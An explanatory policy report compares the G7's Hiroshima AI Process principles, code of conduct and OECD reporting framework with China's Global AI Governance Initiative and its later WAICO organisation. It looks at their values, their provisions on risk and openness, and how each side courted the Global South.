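# The G7 Hiroshima AI Process and China's Global AI Governance Initiative Compared

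## How two AI governance proposals appeared in the same month

The Hiroshima AI Process and the Global AI Governance Initiative are two proposals for how countries should govern artificial intelligence together. The first comes from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) whose meetings also include the European Union. The second comes from China, whose president, Xi Jinping, announced it on 18 October 2023. Twelve days later, the G7 leaders issued principles and a code of conduct for AI developers. Neither proposal is law anywhere. Each side has since looked for supporters in the Global South, a loose term for developing and emerging countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

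### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan held the G7's rotating one-year presidency in 2023, so it shaped the agenda and hosted the leaders' summit, which took place in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. In their communiqué, the leaders wrote that the governance of new digital technologies "has not necessarily kept pace" with the technologies themselves. They told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and to hold its discussions by the end of the year. Suggested topics included copyright, transparency and disinformation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI, an international public-private partnership, were to help. The OECD's members are mostly wealthy democracies, and it had published AI principles in 2019.

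The Hiroshima AI Process was Japan's idea, as Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, said in a speech in Kyoto on 9 October, which the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Internet Governance Forum 2023* (2023) reproduces. He argued that generative AI crosses borders, that fake images and disinformation made with it can disrupt a society, and that governments had to balance promotion against regulation. He promised the benefits of common rules to "the entire international community, including the Global South". He also wanted to build Japan's AI industry, and in the same speech he announced public support for Japanese computing services and foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks). Matsuo Yutaka, who chaired the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council, placed Japan between countries that promote AI and countries that lean toward regulating it, according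 to the Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024). This is a flattering description from a government adviser, but the result does look like such a compromise, since it contains detailed advice and no penalties.

By September the ministers had an outline. The G7's ministerial statement of 7 September 2023 endorsed four pieces of work:

- an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI
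- guiding principles for everyone involved with AI
- a code of conduct for organisations developing the most capable systems
- joint projects on responsible AI tools and practices

It also listed ten possible principles for developers. Copyright and data protection were not among them, and the ministers said only that they would keep considering both subjects. The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), which went out for public comment five weeks later, on 13 October, added them as an eleventh principle. Covington (2023), a law firm, told its clients that the European Commission's survey would close only a week after that, on 20 October.

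On 30 October the G7 leaders' statement (2023) welcomed the finished principles and the code, and called on developers to commit to the code. All three documents concern "advanced AI systems", the G7's term for the most capable models, including foundation models and generative AI. In shortened form, the eleven principles are:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development and release.
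2. Find and fix vulnerabilities and patterns of misuse after release.
3. Publish each system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.
4. Share information about risks and report incidents.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks.
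8. Give priority to research that reduces safety, security and societal risks.
9. Give priority to systems that address problems such as climate, health and education.
10. Advance international technical standards.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property, and manage the data that goes into systems.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* uses the same eleven headings, with eight pages of actions under them. Under the first heading, for example, it lists dangers developers should test for, including help with biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. Under the third, it lists what a transparency report should contain, including the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).

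On 1 December the ministers agreed on a Comprehensive Policy Framework, which the G7 (2023) published with their statement. Most of it was already public, since it combined the OECD report, the developers' principles and the code. The ministers added a section on joint projects and a version of the principles for all "AI actors", including those who deploy and use AI as well as those who build it. This version applied the existing eleven principles to the wider group wherever they were relevant, and added a twelfth on improving digital literacy and sharing information about new risks. The ministers also adopted a work plan for 2024, when Italy would hold the presidency, to gain the support of more governments, persuade more companies to commit, and design a way to monitor what those companies did. The leaders endorsed the framework later in December, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* by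 Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

### The Chinese Initiative

Xi presented China's proposal in a very different setting, the third international forum of the Belt and Road Initiative, held in Beijing on 17 and 18 October 2023. The initiative, then ten years old, is China's programme of infrastructure, trade and investment abroad. The audience suited a proposal that promises developing countries more say over AI. The guests at the opening included the presidents of Indonesia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Argentina and Russia, the prime ministers of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Hungary, and the UN Secretary-General, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the Third Belt and Road* (2023).

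AI took up only two sentences of the speech, though. In *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development*, Xi (2023) announced eight steps to support Belt and Road cooperation, some of them with funding, including two financing windows of 350 billion yuan each. AI came up in the fifth step, after joint laboratories and exchange visits for young scientists. Xi said that China would put forward an initiative on AI governance and offered exchanges and dialogue about it.

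The details came from the foreign ministry. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) summarised the proposal the same day, and the ministry's English page with the full text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), is dated 20 October. The text is about two pages in print and has three introductory paragraphs followed by eleven unnumbered proposals. The G7 also has eleven, presumably by coincidence. China's proposals range from risk-based testing and privacy to national sovereignty and open-source access. The last one calls for more representation of developing countries and for assistance to close the gap in AI "and its governance capacity". Diplomats usually call such assistance capacity building, meaning help with the skills, computing power, data and institutions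 that a country needs to use and govern AI.

The spokesperson also said the proposal was part of China's effort to advance three earlier initiatives, the Global Development Initiative, the Global Security Initiative and the Global Civilization Initiative. Xi had launched them between 2021 and early 2023, and together they set out how China would like international relations to work. The AI proposal's call for countries to commit to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" repeats a phrase from the Global Security Initiative. The Chinese Initiative therefore applies an existing foreign policy to a new technology, much as the Hiroshima principles build on the OECD's earlier ones.

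Zhang (2023), the Chinese ambassador to the United Nations, then asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text to the General Assembly in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*. The UN did so on 30 October as document A/78/565, under five agenda items, including one on biological weapons. The Assembly did not vote on the Initiative, though the document number can make it look as if the Assembly approved it.

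### The order of events

Put together, the two histories interlock more closely than the October announcements alone would suggest.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 20 May | G7 leaders order the creation of the Hiroshima AI Process |
| 18 July | China's ambassador presents principles for AI governance to the UN Security Council |
| 23 August | Xi calls for broadly agreed AI governance frameworks in a speech to the BRICS countries |
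| 7 September | G7 ministers list ten possible principles and promise a code of conduct |
| 9 October | Kishida says that principles and a code for developers are due that autumn |
| 13 October | The G7's eleven draft principles go out for public comment |
| 17 October | The United States tightens its export controls on advanced chips |
| 18 October | Xi announces the Chinese Initiative |
| 23 October | China sends the Initiative to the UN Secretary-General |
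| 30 October | G7 leaders issue the final principles and code; the UN circulates the Chinese Initiative |
| 1–2 November | The United Kingdom hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |

The G7 process was five months old when Xi announced China's initiative, but China published its complete text before the G7 published the final version of its own. Either side can therefore say that it came first. The dates don't support treating either text as an answer to the other.

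The G7 had settled the main content of its texts before the Belt and Road Forum opened, so that content was not a reply to Xi. Whatever the leaders changed in the last two weeks, the draft of 13 October already contained all eleven principles and the language on democracy and human rights that most distinguishes the G7 texts from the Chinese one.

The possibility that the Hiroshima process influenced China's Initiative is a little harder to dismiss, because Chinese officials could read the public September statement and October draft. But much of the Chinese text also predates October. In July, the ambassador's principles at the Security Council included equal access to AI for developing countries, according to the summary in AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023). In August, Xi told the BRICS countries (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa)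 that governance should make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable", in the version of the speech held by "The World and Japan" Database (2023). Those words reappear almost unchanged in the Initiative. The Hiroshima process could still have spurred China to gather its positions into one document, but only the people who drafted it could confirm this.

Both dates also have ordinary explanations. In May, the G7 leaders had set themselves a year-end deadline, and they had a reason to finish before the British summit, which their statement of 30 October mentions. Xi had a tenth anniversary to mark. There were many AI policy announcements that autumn in any case. President Biden signed an executive order on AI the day the G7 code came out, as VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* noted, and the UN Secretary-General had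 just created an AI advisory board. The UK government (2023) then announced that 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union had agreed a declaration at Bletchley Park on the risks of the most capable AI.

The chip controls are the only event in the sequence with force of law. The United States had first restricted China's access to advanced chips, and to the equipment for making them, on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), dated 17 October, announced three rules to close loopholes. The US Commerce Department added a limit on "performance density", so that manufacturers could no longer design chips to fall just below the old threshold, and required a licence for sales of controlled chips to any company headquartered in China,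 wherever the buyer was located. The Department gave China's military modernisation as its reason. The Bureau's *BIS updated public information page on export controls* (2022), later extended to cover the 2023 rules, explains that the 2023 rules also added licence requirements for more than 40 other countries that presented a heightened risk of passing chips on. The new rule on advanced chips was to take effect on 16 November.

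A day later, China published a proposal opposing "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. The text names no country, but the United States is the likely target. China is unlikely to have written that line overnight in response to the new controls, since the first round was already a year old. The line may also have been aimed at the G7, whose leaders had called export controls "a fundamental policy tool" for keeping technology out of military hands in the same communiqué that created the Hiroshima AI Process.

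### What the documents oblige anyone to do

Neither proposal is legally binding. The G7 code offers "voluntary guidance" to organisations and lets each jurisdiction apply it in its own way while governments work on more lasting rules. The Japanese government's own article wrongly describes the code as listing actions that developers "must abide by". The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) presented the voluntary code as a complement to the EU's legally binding AI Act, which European legislators were then finishing. In *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*, written for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Shrishak (2023) raised the practical problem that a person harmed by an AI system could not use the principles to complain to a regulator or go to court.

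The Chinese Initiative is even looser. It introduces its proposals with the words "we would like to suggest" and addresses most of them to countries rather than companies. It has no signatories and no procedure for countries or companies to commit to it. The G7 leaders did ask developers to sign up to a specific code, which promised monitoring tools, though these did not exist in October 2023. The Initiative supported discussions within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI, but China did not propose an organisation of its own until 2025.

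## What the two texts say about values, sovereignty, risk and access

The G7 texts and the Chinese Initiative have a lot in common, including support for testing, privacy and protection against terrorists. They differ mainly over who may judge a government's use of AI and how freely the technology should spread.

### Democracy and human rights

Both texts invoke democracy. The G7 leaders named "the rule of law and democratic values" among the shared principles they wanted to protect as AI advances. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked countries to align AI with "humanity's common values of peace, development, equity, justice, democracy, and freedom", the last of which does not appear in the G7 text.

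In the code, the G7 tells organisations not to build or deploy AI systems that "undermine democratic values", to check their models for threats to those values, and to prioritise research on upholding them. It doesn't define the values, so each developer has to work out what would undermine them. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe the wider framework as the first such package agreed by the G7's "democratic leaders". The wording is easy for those leaders to accept at home, since they already regard their countries as democracies, but it commits them to a standard by which they can judge other governments and be judged by critics.

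China's Initiative lists democracy among the common values of humanity. The Chinese government calls its own one-party system a democracy, so it can endorse the word without accepting that democracy requires competitive elections. The Initiative also says all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". Together these passages commit China to the view that a country's political system is no reason to deny it AI, but they don't commit it to any position on how a government treats its critics.

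The texts differ more plainly on human rights, a phrase that never appears in the Chinese text. China refers instead to "the rights and interests of humanity" and the "legitimate rights and interests of various groups". It supports personal privacy and opposes discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender, but it describes no claim that a person could make against a government. The G7 asks organisations to respect human rights and due process. It is firmer with governments, which "must abide by their obligations under international human rights law", though this creates no new obligation. The G7 texts differ slightly on the purpose of abiding by these obligations, which is to "promote" respect for human rights in the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and to "ensure" it in the code.

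### Local law and outside interference

China wants AI providers to "respect other countries' national sovereignty and strictly abide by their laws". It also opposes using AI to intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". In Chinese diplomacy, a social system is a country's basic political and economic order, such as socialism under a communist party. These clauses apply to China too, at least on paper. A Chinese company selling in Europe would have to obey European law, and a Chinese state agency that used AI to spread disinformation abroad would be violating China's own proposal. The clauses protect states from one another but don't protect citizens from their own state.

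The G7 also leaves room for national law. It lets each jurisdiction apply the code in its own way and tells organisations to "comply with applicable legal frameworks". That instruction comes at the end of the action on personal data and intellectual property, so the G7 may not have meant it to cover laws on speech.

The larger difference is that the G7 says companies should follow a standard from outside the country where they operate, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under those principles, a company should obey local law and respect internationally recognised human rights wherever it works. Where the two conflict, it should look for ways to honour the rights. China's initiative asks for respect for "the relevant international laws" without naming any.

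### Hard case: a chatbot under a censorship law

This hypothetical case applies the two texts to a situation neither side has addressed. Suppose a country bans an opposition party and requires AI services to refuse questions about it. A foreign company wants to offer its chatbot there.

Under the Chinese Initiative, the company should comply. The clause on local law has no exceptions, and a chatbot that kept discussing the party could count as foreign interference in the country's social order. The Initiative also lists freedom as a common value and opposes "manipulating public opinion" with AI, but the line about manipulation is in the paragraph on sovereignty, next to interference in other countries. It is most naturally read as protecting governments from foreigners, and it seems not to cover a government that manipulates its own public.

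The G7 code's answer is less certain because it calls for both compliance with the law and respect for human rights but doesn't rank them. The UN principles suggest that the company could enter the market if it kept the restriction as narrow as the law allowed and told users that the law was the reason for a refusal. It should also publish the restriction, since the code already calls for developers to report their systems' limitations.

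If a harsher law required the chatbot to repeat falsehoods about the party or pass users' questions to the police, the company should probably stay out, because the G7 calls systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights" unacceptable. Many speech laws don't raise this problem. Germany bans Holocaust denial, for example, and human rights law permits some narrow limits on speech. The company has to decide for itself whether a given law is acceptable, and it has a commercial reason to judge leniently.

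### Who has to act, and who checks

The G7 code is for "organizations", which can include universities, charities and public bodies as well as companies. China addresses developers directly in only one sentence, asking "R&D entities" to make AI more explainable and predictable, improve their data and keep AI under human control. Because China writes mainly for countries, it can raise military AI, which the G7 code leaves out, and ask "major countries" in particular to be "prudent and responsible" about it. This focus on countries also makes compliance hard to judge, because China attaches no test to any of these requests.

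The G7 eventually built a weak check on its code. Its ministers called for monitoring tools in March 2024, and the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) records that it gave the job to the OECD. The resulting reporting framework is a questionnaire in which organisations publicly describe how they apply the code. A task force of 17 organisations, named in the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, helped shape it. The task force included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral, but no Chinese organisations. The G7 settled the final version in December 2024, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and the OECD launched it on 7 February 2025.

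The process has four steps, which the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out:

1. An organisation commits to the code, answers every question and attests that its answers are accurate.
2. The OECD checks that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that no answer is missing and that the links work. It does not check whether the answers are true.
3. The OECD publishes the whole report and lists the organisation under the framework's brand. The listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.
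4. The organisation reports again within a year. The OECD may remove an organisation that fails to do so, gave false information or acted against its own report.

The OECD doesn't look for falsehoods, so the threat of removal is real only if a journalist, researcher or whistleblower finds one.

The original questionnaire had seven sections, which Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) summarises as risk evaluation, risk management and security, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling of AI content, safety research, and wider human interests. Organisations submitted 25 reports in 2025 and another 35 by the end of November 2026, according to the OECD's public list. The 60 reports come from more than 40 organisations in 11 countries. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have each reported twice. Meta and Mistral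 are not on the list, although both sat on the task force and Mistral has pledged to report. Amazon and SoftBank have not filed since 2025.

The number of reporting organisations is a poor guide to how much of advanced AI the framework covers, because a South Korean preparatory school and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, each count as much as OpenAI.

The quality of the reports also varies. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, studied the first 24 reports, ran a survey with 110 responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and a third relied heavily on links to other documents. Many companies described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. This was partly because many of the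 framework's 39 questions asked only whether an organisation did something. Bogen and colleagues still judged the framework a significant advance and found that writing a report helped companies find gaps and clarify responsibilities. Brookings, which published the study, takes donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so the criticisms are probably more informative than the praise.

The OECD (2025) was more positive about the first round, concluding that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" for handling risk. But it relied only on the companies' own accounts.

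The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency. It separates model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the relevant questions, and it adds questions about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, which makes practices easier to compare, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. More than 50 organisations pledged to use version 2.0 (OECD, 2026). France had no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, more than any other country that year.

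Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those described specific ways of identifying the risks. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that only eight said they assess the tools, data and connected systems an agent can reach as well as the model itself. The agent questions now let readers see a gap like this across the industry, which was hard to do with the essays of 2025, but readers still can't tell whether any one company's answer is true.

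No Chinese developer has reported. This is weak evidence about what Chinese companies would be willing to disclose, because the rules appear to exclude them. In the first round, an organisation had to come from a member of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or from a country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China is in none of these groups. The same rule excluded companies from 13 countries whose governments had joined the Friends Group, Japan's voluntary network of supporters of the Hiroshima AI Process.

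The Chinese Initiative has no comparable check, since it contains no questionnaire, public list or body to receive reports. China calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but does not specify who would review it. The G7 is ahead on this point, although its own supporters want more. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group in the Hiroshima process's community of partners, told the G7 in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights.

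### Where the texts agree on risk

The two texts overlap most on technical safety. China supports a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with stricter management for riskier systems. The G7 also asks for measures "commensurate to the risks", but gives far more detail. It says developers should test in secure environments at several stages, using independent outsiders as well as their own staff. Unlike China's text, it lists hazards to look for, including interference with critical infrastructure, models that train other models, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city.

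The G7 wants developers to be able to trace datasets, processes and decisions, and China wants AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced". Both also support privacy. The G7 suggests training methods that stop a model from revealing confidential data, and it asks companies to disclose their policies on users' prompts. China calls for privacy laws and opposes the "illegal collection and use of personal information", which does not cover collection that a government has made legal.

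Both texts also aim to keep AI away from terrorists and criminals. The G7 tells organisations not to build systems that "facilitate terrorism", while China asks countries to work together against "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups". China's text doesn't define "extreme forces", and some governments would apply the label to peaceful opponents.

Despite these differences, a developer that followed the G7 code closely would satisfy nearly everything China asks of developers. The main exception is human control, which the Chinese initiative mentions explicitly and the G7 code covers only indirectly, for instance in its warning about self-replicating models.

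### Open release and restrictions on access

The two texts differ on who should get the technology. China wants countries to share knowledge and "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms". The G7 code never mentions open source, but it asks developers to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model, so the G7 wants companies to store them securely, limit access and guard against insider threats. A company could do all this and still publish a model, but the code does not encourage it.

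China also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". Under this wording, an exclusive group is objectionable only if it obstructs other countries. A G7 official could therefore argue that voluntary safety advice obstructs nobody. China might reply that advice built on democratic values still draws an ideological line.

China rejects "unilateral coercive measures" and "technological monopolies" in the same line, probably with the American chip controls in mind. The G7's October texts do not mention export restrictions. On access, they offer only the leaders' general hope that AI would help with "closing digital divides".

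### Hard case: publishing a model with dangerous cyber abilities

This example also applies the texts to a case neither side has ruled on. Suppose a developer trains a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks. The developer wants to publish the weights for anyone to download.

The G7 code calls for developers to test for offensive cyber capabilities, but a positive result doesn't rule out release. Defenders can use the same capabilities to find and repair flaws, and the G7 accepts that they "might be appropriate to include in a system". The developer must then reduce the risk before release and watch for misuse afterwards. Releasing the weights openly makes both much harder, because users can train away the safeguards, and the developer can't see what they do on their own computers or take the model back. The code's advice on protecting weights doesn't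 settle whether to release such a model openly, because it covers theft and "unsanctioned release", not a release the company has approved.

On balance, the code counts against publication, at least until the developer has good evidence that the remaining risk is small. Offering the model through a supervised online service, perhaps to defenders first, would fit the code better. A supporter of open release could fairly argue that one more tool adds little danger if attackers already have similar ones. The code has no threshold for deciding when that argument succeeds.

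The Chinese Initiative gives grounds for both publishing and restricting this model. Its support for open source has no exception for dangerous models, but China also wants risk-based testing, joint action against criminal misuse and AI that "always remains under human control". A regulator could reasonably put the model in a top risk category and block its publication. Deciding who may then use it is harder. Sharing it only with companies from friendly countries would be compatible with the G7 code, but would closely resemble the exclusive arrangement that China opposes.

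### The texts side by side

| Subject | G7 texts | Chinese Initiative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democracy | A value that AI systems must not undermine | One of six values common to humanity |
| Human rights | States must meet existing obligations; companies should follow UN principles | No mention of the phrase |
| Local law | Comply, but respect human rights too | Comply strictly |
| Main audience | Organisations developing advanced AI | States |
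| Check | Public reports since 2025, with no verification of their truth | None |
| Testing | Detailed methods and a list of hazards | General call for testing by risk level |
| Open-source release | No stated position; protect model weights | In favour |
| Exclusive groups and coercive measures | No mention | Opposed |
| Case: censored chatbot | Depends on how far the law goes | Comply |
| Case: open model with cyber abilities | Probably withhold until the risk is small | Unclear |

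## How each side sought support in the Global South

A developing country might want an international AI initiative to give it a voice in making the rules, help in building its capacity to use and regulate AI, and access to the technology. Getting one doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a country can have a seat on a committee but no data centre, or can buy AI from companies whose rules it did not help write.

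### The offers of October 2023

Both sides touched on all three in 2023, though China promised more.

| Offer | G7 texts | Chinese Initiative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A voice in making rules | Ministers should consult other economies, "including developing and emerging economies" | More "representation and voice of developing countries" |
| Capacity building | Developers should "support digital literacy initiatives" | Countries should "provide assistance to developing countries" |
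| Access to technology | A hope of "closing digital divides" | Equal rights to develop and use AI, with open-source release |

The G7 leaders offered consultation but kept the drafting for themselves. The G7 code's line on digital literacy applied to the public everywhere, not to developing countries in particular. China wanted "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" for all countries, which goes well beyond consultation. But neither side committed funding or set numerical targets or deadlines, so governments in developing countries could not have budgeted for either side's proposals.

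Few of the companies the G7 was addressing are in the Global South, so it was always likely to offer developing countries little, and Japan had to add to that offer.

### Japan's Friends Group

Kishida launched the Friends Group in Paris on 2 May 2024, at an event alongside an OECD ministerial meeting. It began with 49 countries and regions, according to *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). A government joins by supporting the "spirit" of the Hiroshima AI Process, without signing a treaty or taking on legal duties.

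About two-thirds of the founding members of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group were European, including the EU and all 27 of its member states. Japan has since recruited mostly outside Europe. Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Vietnam joined in 2024, according to the website of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt followed in 2025, bringing the total to 57 countries and the EU, according to the ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (29 October 2025). By February 2026 the Philippines, Senegal and Peru had joined and the group had 62 members, according to the ministry's Japanese-language progress report, *広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告* (2026). The group had 66 members a month later.

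Members of the Friends Group can voice their views but have no vote on the G7's texts. They meet online during the year and in Tokyo about once a year to exchange information and discuss governance, according to *ICT国際戦略の推進* (2026), the annual white paper of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The G7 countries made the main decisions, including the final ones on the reporting framework.

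Many members of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group do not attend its meetings. About 40 countries and regions attended the first Tokyo meeting in February 2025, when the group had 55 members, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025). By the second, on 15 and 16 March 2026, the group had grown to 66 members, but only 34 took part, according to the ministry's official summary, *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends* (2026).

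But the developing countries that did come took the meeting seriously. Eight countries besides Japan sent someone of ministerial rank, including Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Peru. The Malaysian and Cambodian ministers gave the keynote speeches.

At the meeting, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) produced an Action Plan of voluntary projects for members and partner organisations to carry out over the coming year. Some give Southeast Asian governments a modest part in shaping how the principles work in practice. Singapore and Japan plan to compare the Hiroshima code with the AI guide of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Thailand's foreign ministry plans to co-host a workshop where officials from the region can test an OECD policy toolkit.

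Other entries in the plan's annex contain few new commitments. Nine of the 20 come from companies, and several describe work already under way. Autodesk, a design software company, cites more than 40 "transparency cards" it has already published.

The World Bank made the most substantial promise on capacity building when it announced an AI Academy at the Tokyo meeting. The Bank and the Japanese ministry plan to hold courses in Japan for members of the Friends Group. Subjects include skills, infrastructure, local-language applications and "small AI", meaning cheaper systems that need less computing power. The plan gives no budget, number of places or starting date.

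Japan's aid agency, the Japan International Cooperation Agency, ran an online course on AI for the Global South in 2025 and planned a larger one for 2026. The Action Plan doesn't report how many people took the 2025 course or what they learned.

Japan also courted a few governments more personally. From 14 to 20 March 2026 it hosted AI policy officials from Brazil, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South* (2026). They attended the Friends Group meeting, visited laboratories, discussed future cooperation on training with Matsuo at the University of Tokyo, and had four pitch or networking sessions with Japanese startups. The ministry is open about wanting the week both to educate the officials and to promote Japanese businesses.

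Access to technology is the weakest part of the Friends Group's offer. The closest commitment in the Action Plan is from the United Nations Development Programme, which intends to help 14 governments obtain computing power and technical training for African infrastructure. Japan finances digital infrastructure abroad separately from the group. The white paper reports that a state-backed Japanese fund approved up to $86 million in 2022 and a further $91 million in 2024 for data centres in India. The first approval came before the Friends Group existed, so it did not depend on India joining.

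### China's plans and its new organisation

China began with capacity building. In September 2024, two months after a UN resolution on the subject, foreign minister Wang Yi presented the *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* in New York. The plan covered infrastructure, training and data, and set a verifiable target of ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025.

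American observers were suspicious of this emphasis. *Assessing US-China tech competition in the Global South* (Dohmen 2024) summarises a private workshop that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held that July. Participants said that China separated capacity building from governance and presented Western-style rules as a cost that poor countries could not afford. The participants were anonymous and were looking for ways to help the United States compete, so their account isn't neutral. The cost argument is also reasonable for a country with few AI companies and few regulators.

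On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University. The plan repeated much of the 2023 Initiative but put more emphasis on computing power, data centres and other infrastructure.

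For almost a year, no country publicly joined the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) noted. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says the organisation aims for AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and told the conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the same conference, Xi described WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South".

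On paper, WAICO gives its members a stronger voice than the Friends Group does. Its Council takes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. Any state may join. The organisation plans to train people, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work. It will also harmonise technical standards, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities. Standards can determine whose products work together, so a seat on the Council could be valuable.

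It is unclear how much influence the smaller members will have. WAICO was still settling its leadership after the ceremony, and its headquarters are in Shanghai. Starr (2026), in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*, noted that Brazil, Malaysia and Russia were the only members besides China in the top 30 of a British index of national AI capacity. Most of the others will depend on China for expertise, at least at first. SESEC thought WAICO might produce real pluralism or simply spread Chinese-led standards, and nobody can tell which until the Council has made some decisions.

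Some members also hope to sell. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said that membership would help "effectively promote Russian developments" abroad.

China's clearest pledge on capacity building is 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, or 1,000 a year. Xi announced it at the conference, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) and Starr both report it. If China divided the places equally among WAICO's 37 other founding members, each would get about 27 a year, and fewer if it included developing countries outside WAICO. That could make a real difference to a small ministry, but it won't do much for Indonesia, which has more than 280 million people.

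To widen access, China plans centres for applying AI in Southeast Asia, the Arab states, Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean. It also wants more countries to use Mazu, its existing AI-based system for early warnings of dangerous weather.

WAICO was not fully operating by November 2026. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. China was the first of 38 founding members to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but its member count is consistent with SESEC's earlier list of 37.

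### What developing countries have received

By late 2026 Japan had completed more activities than China, which had made larger promises. Japan and its partners had held two meetings, an online course and a week of visits. China had a signed treaty and a number of training places, but no working organisation. The comparison is slightly unfair to China, because the Friends Group is two years older than WAICO and its activities are much easier to arrange.

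Neither list addresses what many developing countries lack. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) write that getting developing countries onto a list of signatories is not difficult. They argue that inclusion should mean the ability to evaluate models, regulate what governments buy, build datasets and get computing power. They put the number of data centres in Africa at about 260, less than 6% of the American total. Their scepticism about counting members is notable because both scholars work at Fudan, and their centre published the report for the conference where Xi launched WAICO.

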